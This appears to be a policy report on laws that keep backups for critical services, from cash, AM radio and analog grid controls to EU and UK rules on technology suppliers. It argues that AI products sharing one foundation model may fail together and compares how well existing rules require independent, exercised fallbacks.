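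Shops bear most of the direct cost of accepting cash, since they have to count it, guard it and take it to a bank. Customers use the system regularly without being told to, and in 2024 they used cash for about 14% of US consumer payments, according to the Federal Reserve's payment diary. Such regular use is an advantage over a backup that staff test twice a year. But people also still use cash in states that don't require shops to accept it, so the figure doesn't show that laws kept it in use.

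Geer saw a legal right to pay in cash as protecting both civil rights and national security. American cash laws mainly protect people without bank accounts, however, and a rule written for that purpose can fail to preserve cash as a backup. New York City, for example, lets a shop refuse cash if it has a machine that turns banknotes into a prepaid card without a fee. A customer without a bank account can then pay, but only while the card network is working.

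A law on accepting cash also doesn't ensure that people can get it. Many cash machines need electricity and a connection to the customer's bank, so the same outage that stops people's cards may also stop them from withdrawing money. Sweden has addressed part of this problem. Since 2021, its largest banks have had to provide enough places to withdraw cash that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres from one. Inspectors can measure compliance with this rule, as they can with the FAA's 100-mile rule, but a nearby cash machine may still be offline.

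A shop's tills can also fail. In July 2021, Sweden's Coop supermarket chain closed about 800 stores after ransomware spread through software that its till supplier used. A law requiring Coop to accept cash would not have kept them open. Some stores reopened by letting customers scan and pay with a phone app, which in this incident depended less on the failed tills than cash did.

Few Swedes still use cash regularly, so the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, has worked with banks, card companies and shops on making cards usable offline. By its target date of 1 July 2026, people should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel with a physical card and PIN during a communications outage of up to seven days. Normally, the shop's terminal sends each purchase to the customer's bank for approval. Offline, the card's chip checks the PIN and proves cryptographically that the card is genuine, and the terminal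 stores the payment to send later.

Offline payment risks losses because the terminal cannot check whether the customer has enough money or has reported the card stolen. A spending limit on each card reduces those losses, but a low limit might not cover a family's food for a week. The terminal still needs power and working software, so offline cards would help when a cable breaks or a bank's computers fail, but not if an attack disabled the terminals themselves, as the ransomware did to Coop's tills.

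The main attraction of the Swedish approach is that people would use the same cards and terminals every day. However, ordinary purchases do not test the offline function, because the terminals are connected. Shops would have to disconnect their terminals and process a sale to find out whether it works.

### The law on analog controls for the grid

Senators Angus King and Jim Risch introduced Senate Bill 79, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, in January 2017. They cited the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, after which crews restored power by hand. Geer took the bill to be about analog operation and called it "precisely the kind of step that must be taken".

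The bill did much less than Geer's description suggests. It set up a two-year pilot programme between the government's national laboratories and energy companies that volunteered. The participants would look for new classes of vulnerability and evaluate analog devices, physical controls and other ways to isolate the most critical control systems. A working group would then draw up a national strategy. Congress enacted a version in December 2019 as section 5726 of the defence authorization act for 2020.

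The Act required the government to conduct a study, but it did not require any utility to install an analog control or keep one it already had. It also protected companies' shared information from public disclosure. That probably encouraged them to take part, since an attacker could use a list of a power company's weak points. But the protection also makes it hard for outsiders to learn whether the analog devices performed well.

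The Act's best-known public result is the Department of Energy's *National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy*, published in June 2022. It calls on engineers to consider cyberattacks from the start of a design and to limit the damage with physical measures where they can, such as a dosing pump too small to poison the water. A task force also published a classification of vulnerabilities in industrial control systems. These documents may well have improved new designs, but the Act does not prohibit a utility from replacing its last electromechanical relay with a digital one.

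Requiring a study may still have been a sensible first step. In 2017 nobody had shown which analog devices could protect a modern grid at a reasonable cost, and requiring them everywhere could have wasted money or removed useful protection. But the Act did not specify what should happen if the results were good.

### AM radio in cars

AM broadcasts travel far and need only a simple receiver. For national emergencies, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) works with 77 radio stations that have generators and protected communications, and together they can reach over 90% of the US population. Many of them broadcast on AM. By 2023, however, several carmakers, including Tesla, BMW and Volkswagen, had dropped AM from some or all of their electric cars. Ford planned to drop it from most new vehicles but reversed that decision in May 2023, as Congress took up the issue.

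The AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act would direct the Department of Transportation to require AM reception as standard equipment in new passenger vehicles, at no separate charge. Until the rule took effect, carmakers would have to label vehicles without AM reception. Senators Ed Markey and Ted Cruz, who had also sponsored the 2018 timing law, led the bill. A Senate committee approved it in February 2025, and a House committee approved it that September by 50 votes to 1, but committee approval does not bind carmakers.

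Carmakers object that electric motors and their power electronics interfere with AM frequencies. Filters and shielding add cost and weight. The industry cites a Center for Automotive Research estimate that puts the cost at about $3.8 billion over seven years. Spread over 16 million new vehicles a year, that would be about $34 each, though electric cars would account for most of the cost. The industry also argues that drivers can get alerts by phone, FM, satellite radio and the internet.

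The Consumer Technology Association, which opposes the bill, supports this last argument with a survey about the national alert test of October 2023. Only about 1% of respondents had received the test on AM radio. But phone networks were working normally that day, so the survey doesn't show how people would receive alerts if those networks failed, which is what the case for AM depends on.

The more serious weakness is that the bill covers only receivers. A carmaker would have to install an AM radio, but a station's owner could still sell the land under the mast and stop broadcasting. The bill would help stations keep their audience, which may be enough to keep profitable ones on the air, but it would not pay for a rural station's generator.

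The communications regulator requires stations to test the alert system weekly and monthly. These tests check that a message gets through, but they do not normally involve disconnecting the station from the internet or the grid. Many stations now have few local staff, receive their programmes from distant studios over digital links, and connect their alert equipment to the internet. In February 2013, intruders used default passwords to reach such equipment at television stations in Montana and Michigan and broadcast a false warning about zombies. Although an AM signal is analog, the equipment and staff behind it may now depend on digital networks.

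### Which alternatives survived

| Alternative | Strongest duty | Who pays | Regular use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup for GPS time | To provide, if Congress supplies funds | A private company, in theory | None | Studies and trials, no national system |
| VOR beacons | To provide, under FAA policy | The FAA; aircraft owners for receivers | Some flights; practice is advisory | A reduced network with gaps |
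| Cash in US shops | To accept it, in some states and cities | Mainly shops | Daily | Still in use, including where no law requires it |
| Offline cards in Sweden | To provide, largely by agreement | Banks, card companies and shops | Cards daily, offline function rarely | Target date of July 2026 |
| Analog grid controls | To study | The government | Varies by utility | A strategy, with no duty to keep them |
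| AM radio in cars | To provide receivers, if the bill passes | Carmakers and buyers | Daily for some drivers | Approved in committee in 2025 |

The alternatives in the best condition already had equipment and users when the government acted. Keeping cash and the beacons required a decision to stop removing them, whereas the GPS backup required someone to choose a technology, find radio spectrum and raise the money. It is hard to credit the laws themselves for this difference, because a mechanism that people still use has customers and lobbyists to defend it and might have survived for a time without the laws.

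Funding explains more of the difference between the beacons and the timing system. The FAA was responsible for the beacons and had a budget for them, although the programme ended early. The Department of Transportation had a deadline but no money to build anything, and the private investor provided for in the law never appeared. An agency that must provide a system without funding tends to study it instead, because a trial is the most it can afford.

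A backup also needs both a provider and users. The beacon policy comes closest to ensuring this, since the FAA runs the transmitters and commercial aircraft must carry an independent navigation system. American cash laws require shops to accept cash but don't require banks to supply it, and the AM bill would require carmakers to install radios but wouldn't require broadcasters to stay on air. A government could fully enforce either requirement and still lose the service if banks stopped supplying cash or AM stations closed.

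None of these rules requires regular use of the whole backup with the primary disconnected. The weekly alert tests and VOR receiver checks come closest, but each tests only one link. This is a serious gap, since flight checks found missing beacon coverage that the plans had not shown. A duty to exercise the backup would cost more than a duty to keep the equipment, because exercises take staff time and interrupt normal service. The duty could start fairly small, such as one hour a year in which each large supermarket sells food with its payment terminals offline.

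The FAA's landing standard and the Swedish card target also list what the backup must work without. A pilot must be able to land without GPS and three other aids, and a Swedish shopper should be able to pay by card during a week without data communications. A rule that only requires "cash", "radio" or "analog" doesn't ensure this independence, because engineers can connect an old mechanism to a new network without changing its name. A comparable rule for a control room that uses AI would have to name the model, its supplier's network and the login service, and require staff to run the backup with all three switched off.

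## Supplier limits and resilience duties for infrastructure operators

Governments seldom require an operator to run a service with a named AI model switched off. More often, they restrict which suppliers the operator may use, or require it to plan for disruption but let it decide how. Four questions help to judge whether such a rule would leave the public with an independent backup: does it name the function that must survive, set a minimum level of service, require someone to look for causes that could disable the primary system and the backup together, and require exercises?

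### Caps and bans on telecom suppliers

In January 2020, the British government barred "high-risk vendors", in practice mainly the Chinese company Huawei, from the core of 5G and full-fibre networks. It capped their share of the access network, which connects customers to the core, at 35%. The National Cyber Security Centre advised that this cap balanced the risk of using such vendors against the risk of having too few suppliers.

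A cap on a supplier's share needs a unit of measurement. The UK government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* limits Huawei to 35% of the premises that a full-fibre network passes and, for other parts of that network, to 35% of each class of equipment. For 5G, the *Monitoring direction under s105Z12* requires Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, to collect the percentage separately for five classes of base station, which would make it hard for an operator to hide its dependence by replacing only small, unimportant sites.

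The cap limits the size of a failure, but it does not create a backup. If a flaw disabled all the Huawei equipment in a fibre network, up to 35% of premises would lose their connection. Other suppliers' equipment could not take over, because it serves different premises. The cap also applies only to Huawei, so one company may supply the equipment for the remaining 65%.

In July 2020, after new US sanctions on Huawei, the UK government decided to remove all the company's equipment from 5G networks by 2027. The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. In 2022, legal notices made the decision binding on 35 operators, according to the government's *Huawei legal notices issued*. Operators received an extra 11 months, until the end of 2023, to remove Huawei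 from the core of their 5G networks, according to Comms Business' *Huawei kit removal legal documents handed to operators*. For fibre, the government kept the cap and moved its deadline to October 2023.

Removing an untrusted supplier can make a country's networks less diverse. If three suppliers provide 35%, 35% and 30% of base stations, a flaw in one supplier's equipment can disable at most 35% of sites. If operators remove one supplier and the other two each provide half, a single flaw can disable 50%. The British government recognized this problem and published a strategy to attract new suppliers in November 2020.

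The European Union's 5G toolbox, which member states agreed on in January 2020, comes closer to requiring diversity. Its strategic measure SM05 calls for each operator to have a multi-vendor strategy that avoids major dependence on one supplier, or on several suppliers with a similar risk profile. The second condition matters because two companies under the same government's influence may give little more protection than one. But the toolbox is not binding, and by June 2023 only ten member states had restricted high-risk suppliers, according to the European Commission.

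On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make part of this approach compulsory. The Commission could restrict suppliers from countries it considers a cybersecurity concern, across the 18 sectors that EU cybersecurity law treats as critical. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove the listed suppliers' key components. The Commission could also require diversification, but the proposal is mainly about foreign influence. It still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

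Such a law could make backups less independent if regulators applied it to AI without considering the backup model. A power company that replaced a Chinese backup model with the American model it already used as its primary would remove a supplier the Commission distrusts, but it would also lose its only alternative model.

### Planning for the loss of a supplier in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm has to identify its critical or important functions and set recovery times for them. Under Article 29, before signing a technology contract that supports one of these functions, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on that supplier or a closely connected one. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such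 as using a second supplier, but it does not have to adopt any of them.

Article 28 requires the firm to have and test a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. Under Article 11, most firms must also test their continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch from primary to redundant systems. The older rules on cash, radio and GPS mostly lacked such testing duties.

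DORA's strictest rules on shared causes of failure apply to central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds. Article 12 requires each depository to have a second processing site, far enough from the first to have a "distinct risk profile". The distance protects well against a flood or a local power cut, but not against a flaw in software that both sites run.

EU regulators also oversee the most important suppliers directly. They published their first list of these suppliers on 18 November 2025 (Katten, *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*), with 19 companies on it (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*). Regulators began with the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires firms to keep (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’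 tech providers to financial sector*). Those registers could help regulators find a dependence that no single bank can see, such as 200 banks using the same small software company.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury may designate a supplier only if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it (Bank of England, *Critical third parties approach 2024*, 2024). The first four designations, of companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, took effect on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury named BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

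None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, but the regulators oversee only services that are systemic to finance. A model on a designated company's cloud may therefore fall outside the regime.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. After the July designations, the committee said only that the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use expands, Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports. The process is slow, with three months for the supplier to respond and up to three more for the decision, according to Linklaters' *UK lays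 out six month process to choose critical third parties*. If the Treasury had first written to an AI developer on the day of the November announcement, the decision could have taken until mid-May 2027.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, sets out a designated supplier's duties in its rules (PRA, 2024). Within a year, the supplier must map the people, technology and essential subcontractors behind each systemic service, and how they depend on one another (rule 4.9). It must prepare for the end of the service, including a transfer to another provider (4.11), and regularly test how it would cope with severe but plausible disruption (5.2). It must also rehearse its incident plan with a representative sample of its customers within a year and at least every two years after that (5.4). For the first four designated companies, both one-year deadlines fall in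 July 2027.

The weak point is the minimum level of service, because the supplier sets its own maximum tolerable disruption (4.10). Suppose a cloud supplier sets this limit at eight hours, but a bank can go only four hours without the service before its customers are harmed. The supplier could restore service after seven hours and stay within its limit, but the bank would have needed a fallback for at least three hours. However, under Rule 7.2 the bank receives the supplier's figure in advance, so it can plan for the gap.

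A supplier can reduce some of this risk through its own design. Form3 runs its payment services on several clouds at once to keep payments moving if one cloud fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. But if every cloud runs the same Form3 software, one bug could stop the service on all of them.

AI can also fail without an outage. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a bank that starts to serve a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores applications quickly, but the scores become less and less accurate. Shelby argues that resilience rules would miss this because they measure how long a service is unavailable. That is a fair criticism of limits expressed only in hours, but the PRA rules also define disruption to include a service "not performing as intended". A regulator could require suppliers to set a limit for accuracy as well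 as downtime.

### Duties on operators and on AI systems

The NIS2 directive is the main EU cybersecurity law for energy, water, transport and other essential services. Article 21 requires operators to take measures for business continuity, including backup management and disaster recovery, and to secure their supply chains, taking into account the weaknesses of each direct supplier. But NIS2 does not set a minimum supply of water or electricity or require a backup to differ from the primary system.

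Operators often buy a finished product from another company, so the developer of the underlying foundation model is not their direct supplier. Article 22 of NIS2 lets EU bodies assess critical supply chains, which could reveal a shared developer, but these assessments cover the whole EU, not an individual waterworks. National governments have also been slow to put NIS2 into national law. The deadline was October 2024, and in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 governments that had not reported doing so in full.

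A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, focuses more on the service itself. Article 13 requires designated operators to plan how they would resume an essential service and to consider alternative supply chains. The operator and its national regulator still decide the level of service and the degree of independence.

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Article 15, developers must make high-risk systems resilient to errors and faults, which they "may" do through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not require the backup to differ from the primary system, so a second copy of the same model could count.

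The EU has also postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for AI in uses such as infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Shelby points out that financial firms cannot wait for those dates, because DORA and the UK's resilience rules already apply to AI that supports an important service. He also argues that companies often assign AI rules and resilience rules to different departments, so a model can pass a fairness review without anyone asking what happens if it becomes unavailable. That seems likely, but he does not measure how common it is.

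The most practical advice on fallbacks is not legally binding. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, maintain staff's manual skills, and build in a way to bypass the AI or let it fail safely. They also advise against using language models to make safety decisions. An operator that followed all of this advice would probably have a working fallback. To enforce the advice, a regulator would first have to decide how much service the fallback should provide and for how long.

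### What US regulators can order

The United States has no single law on backups for infrastructure, so requirements vary by sector. The most useful existing rule is EOP-008, a mandatory standard from the grid standards body NERC for the control centres that run the high-voltage grid. Operators must have backup functionality that can take over within two hours, and the primary and the backup must not depend on each other. Every year, operators must test the transition and run the backup for at least two continuous hours.

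EOP-008 specifies the function, sets a time limit, requires exercises and forbids the primary and backup centres from depending on each other. But it does not stop the two centres from running the same software with the same bug. It is unclear whether the rule would stop both from relying on one AI model in a supplier's data centre, because each would depend on the supplier and not on the other centre. A two-hour test would also end too early to expose a backup that relied on four hours of stored data.

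The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could try to close these gaps. It can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, as it did for data centres in July 2026, but it cannot write the standard itself. Its authority under section 215 of the Federal Power Act covers the bulk power system but not local distribution, which states regulate. FERC could probably require a different backup for a control centre's software, but section 215 does not let it order a company to build more generating or transmission capacity.

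Federal authority over water is much weaker. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated systems, prepare emergency response plans, and certify both to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years. In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, with support from water industry associations. A federal appeals court suspended the policy that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

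The dispute was about the EPA's authority and procedure, so it did not settle whether the inspections would have worked. It suggests that a regulator should not rely on an old inspection power to require AI backups. The legal risk has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress could avoid the problem by giving the EPA explicit authority, though small water companies would still need money to comply.

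In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's business computers led the company to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then used its emergency powers to issue security directives requiring important pipeline companies to separate their business and control networks, so that pipelines can keep operating safely if attackers compromise the business side. An AI model that runs in the business network would therefore need a fallback if the pipeline could not operate safely without it. The directives expire unless regularly renewed, and in November 2024 the TSA proposed permanent rules to replace them.

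The Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine many of the technology companies that serve banks. The credit union regulator had a similar power until Congress let it lapse at the end of 2001. Three federal financial regulators issued a paper with influential guidance on backups in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had disrupted markets in New York. The paper applies to firms that are critical to clearing and settlement, the steps that complete a payment or a trade. These firms should aim to recover within hours, and their backup sites should not rely on the same transport, telecommunications, water, power or staff as the primary site.

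That list is a test for shared causes, and an AI model and its supplier could easily be added to it. The paper describes sound practice and is not a regulation, but bank examiners have considerable influence over the firms they supervise.

### Federal purchasing and the case for designation

The US government can set terms for what it buys without waiting for a new regulator. Since 2019 it has used this power to stop agencies from buying Huawei equipment. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to avoid becoming locked in to one AI vendor, for instance by making sure they can move their data and models elsewhere. A contract could go further and require the vendor to name its base model, give notice before changing it, and take part in a drill with that model unavailable.

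An agency first has to know which products it already depends on. Schwartz, Banghart and McGiff ran an exercise in April 2024 on the dominance of single products in federal computing. They recommended that NIST define this risk and develop ways for organizations to measure it, and that the White House direct agencies to identify where they have such dependence. If the government cannot yet measure its own dependence on single products, a precise legal limit on it would be premature.

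The armed forces offer a better model for preserving a function. A federal law requires that, by the end of fiscal year 2030, every military base have enough energy for its critical missions at least 99.9% of the time. That allows less than nine hours of interruption a year (0.1% of 8,760 hours). The services also run "black start" exercises, disconnecting a base from the grid to see what stops working. The same approach would suit a base's AI systems, but purchasing rules and military law don't apply to most private utilities.

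Some organizations would start by making AI a critical infrastructure sector. The US government recognizes 16 sectors and assigns each a lead agency. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes AI data centres as the seventeenth. It reports that 60% of US critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI, and argues that no agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on the data centres that run it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which the group calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

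The group proposes, among other measures, duplicating power, cooling and AI hardware, and spreading important systems across distant sites. Distance would help against a storm or a small attack, though the March strikes hit two countries in one day. Duplicates of the same AI model would still make the same mistakes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* proposes a sector that also includes model developers, chip makers and the platforms that deliver AI services. This broader definition fits the problem of shared models better, because a flaw in a foundation model can spread to the applications built on it wherever they run. The group applies four criteria from CISA: a sector should have a common function, its disruption should cause severe harm, existing rules should be inadequate, and coordination should bring a real benefit.

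AI plausibly meets the second and third criteria when essential services depend on it. Its common function is harder to identify, since the same model may help to run a hospital, write advertisements and check computer code. Coordination would help agencies warn all users of a flawed model at once. But designation alone would not require anyone to keep a backup. Americans for Responsible Innovation also asks Congress to authorize security baselines, which could make the primary system less likely to fail but still leave a water company without a backup if it did.

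Travis Rosiek, an executive at Rubrik, which sells data recovery products, supported a federal designation for AI in SC Media when none existed. He wants companies to practise recovering from model failures and prefers flexible targets to checklists. Rubrik would benefit from such a policy, but the history of infrastructure rules also supports flexible targets.

### How the rules compare

The table applies the four questions to the main instruments. "Set by" shows who decides when the rule itself gives no figure.

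| Instrument | Names the function? | Minimum service? | Looks for shared causes? | Requires exercises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK limits on Huawei | No | No | Only dependence on Huawei | No |
| EU 5G toolbox (voluntary) | No | No | Suppliers with similar risks | No |
| DORA | Yes | Set by the firm | Mainly connected suppliers and sites | Yes, yearly for most firms |
| UK critical third parties | Yes | Set by the supplier | Maps dependencies | Yes, every two years or more often |
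| NIS2 | Covers whole operators | No | Weaknesses of direct suppliers | No fixed schedule |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No, covers the AI system | No | No | No |
| NERC's EOP-008 | Yes | Backup within two hours | Dependence between the two centres | Yes, yearly |
| US law on water systems | Partly | No | Only through a general risk assessment | No |
| TSA pipeline directives | Yes | Safe operation | Dependence on business networks | Yes, yearly |
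| US bank paper of 2003 (guidance) | Yes | Recovery within hours | Shared utilities, transport and staff | Yes |

None of these instruments specifically requires an operator to check whether the primary system and its backup use the same AI model, although several could cover this if a regulator interpreted general words such as "dependency" broadly. The best of these rules specify a service and a time limit, and they were written after a large disruption or for an industry with a long history of blackouts.

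### Two products built on one model

A bank could comply with much of this law and still have no independent backup. Suppose it uses an AI product to decide which payments to hold for fraud checks, and buys a second product as a backup. The two vendors have different owners, write their own software and use different cloud providers, but both products use the same foundation model.

Under DORA, the bank can show that its suppliers are not closely connected. It has an exit plan for each, and every year its staff switch from the first product to the second. The switch works because the model behind both products is running normally during the test. A power company could do the same under NIS2, since it has assessed both direct suppliers. Even a 35% limit on each vendor would not help, because the bank could buy a third product built on the same model.

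For illustration, suppose each product fails on 2% of difficult cases and half of those failures come from the shared model. The beta-factor formula gives:

P(both) ≈ 0.5 × 0.02 + (0.5 × 0.02)² = 0.0101

If the products failed independently, both would fail on 0.04% of cases. The bank would instead have about 25 times as many joint failures as it would expect from its two contracts. Both products would also stop at the same time if the developer withdrew the model.

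The bank may not know that the model is the same. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies in an AI supply chain may keep knowledge of risks confidential or may not recognize risks they have created. Some risks also appear only when different companies' technologies interact. Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover developers and other suppliers as well as the companies that use AI. Microsoft helped fund the research, though giving AI suppliers more duties does not obviously serve its interests.

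DORA's contract registers might reveal the link if both vendors buy access to the model from its developer, because firms have to record important subcontractors. The registers would be less useful if both vendors downloaded the same free model and ran it on their own computers, because the developer would not be providing a service and the vendors might have no subcontractor to declare.

A regulator could deal with this by requiring vendors to disclose the base model and version behind each product, including models they run themselves. The bank could then hold a drill with that model disabled in both products, which would show whether a withdrawal or outage would disrupt both. To find shared mistakes, the bank would still have to run both products on the same past cases.

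### Outcomes or prescribed differences

A government can require a result, such as "keep 60% of the water flowing for 72 hours", or prescribe how the backup must differ from the main system, such as "the backup must not contain AI". The TSA has tried both approaches to pipeline security. Its July 2021 directive listed specific technical measures, and companies complained that some did not suit their equipment. A year later, the TSA replaced much of the list with security outcomes and let each company propose how to achieve them.

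The financial regulators faced a similar choice over how far apart a bank's two sites should be. A draft of their 2003 paper discussed distances of 200 to 300 miles, but the final version gave no mileage and described the shared causes of failure the sites should avoid. This is a sensible compromise, because two sites 300 miles apart can depend on one telephone network, while a shorter distance may be enough if the sites use different networks and power supplies.

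Outcome rules work best when a drill can show whether the operator has achieved the outcome. A regulator can disconnect a supplier and measure how much water still flows. It cannot as easily test whether two models would both misread a rare emergency, and the operator may not find out for decades. Operators that set their own test scenarios and minimum service levels also have a reason to make them easy to meet. When shared weaknesses are hard to detect, a rule can require the backup to differ from the main system in a way the regulator can check, such as using no language model or taking its readings from separate sensors.

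Prescriptive rules can also fail, because operators may do only what a rule lists, even when the required difference has little value. Judging by the experiments on AI-written programs, a rule requiring another programming language or vendor would probably have this effect. Such a rule could also stop a company from choosing something better. For example, a water company with good manual controls may not need a second digital system.

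Another danger is that, if the government approves particular backups, most operators will end up with the same one. Approval is expensive for the seller, so few products may have it, and most operators will buy the cheapest of those. The table compares three arrangements in an event that stops the AI at 20 water companies at once, using invented failure rates and assuming that a flaw in a design affects every company that uses it.

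| Backups | Average number of companies without water | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent designs, each with a 5% chance of failure | 1.0 | Almost zero |
| One approved design with a 1% chance of failure | 0.2 | 1% |
| Two independent approved designs, each used by ten companies, with a 1% chance of failure | 0.2 | 0.01% |

Approval reduces the average harm here because careful testing makes the design more reliable. But with a single approved design, the country has a 1% chance of losing every company's supply at once. Approving two designs keeps the benefit of testing and makes that outcome a hundred times less likely, but adds the cost of testing the second. With different numbers, one well-tested design might be so reliable that a second is not worth the money.

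Operators would not divide themselves evenly between two products. The regulator could cap any one design at 35% of the country's capacity, so that at least three would be in use. The regulator would have to count by underlying design, including any base model, since three brands could contain the same controller. Neighbouring operators that supply each other in emergencies should also have different backups, which a national cap would not ensure.

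To apply such a cap, the regulator would need a register of each company's primary and backup systems. An attacker could use that register to find the designs whose failure would affect the most people. The regulator would therefore have to restrict access to it and keep its own copy on a system that attackers could not reach through the same software.
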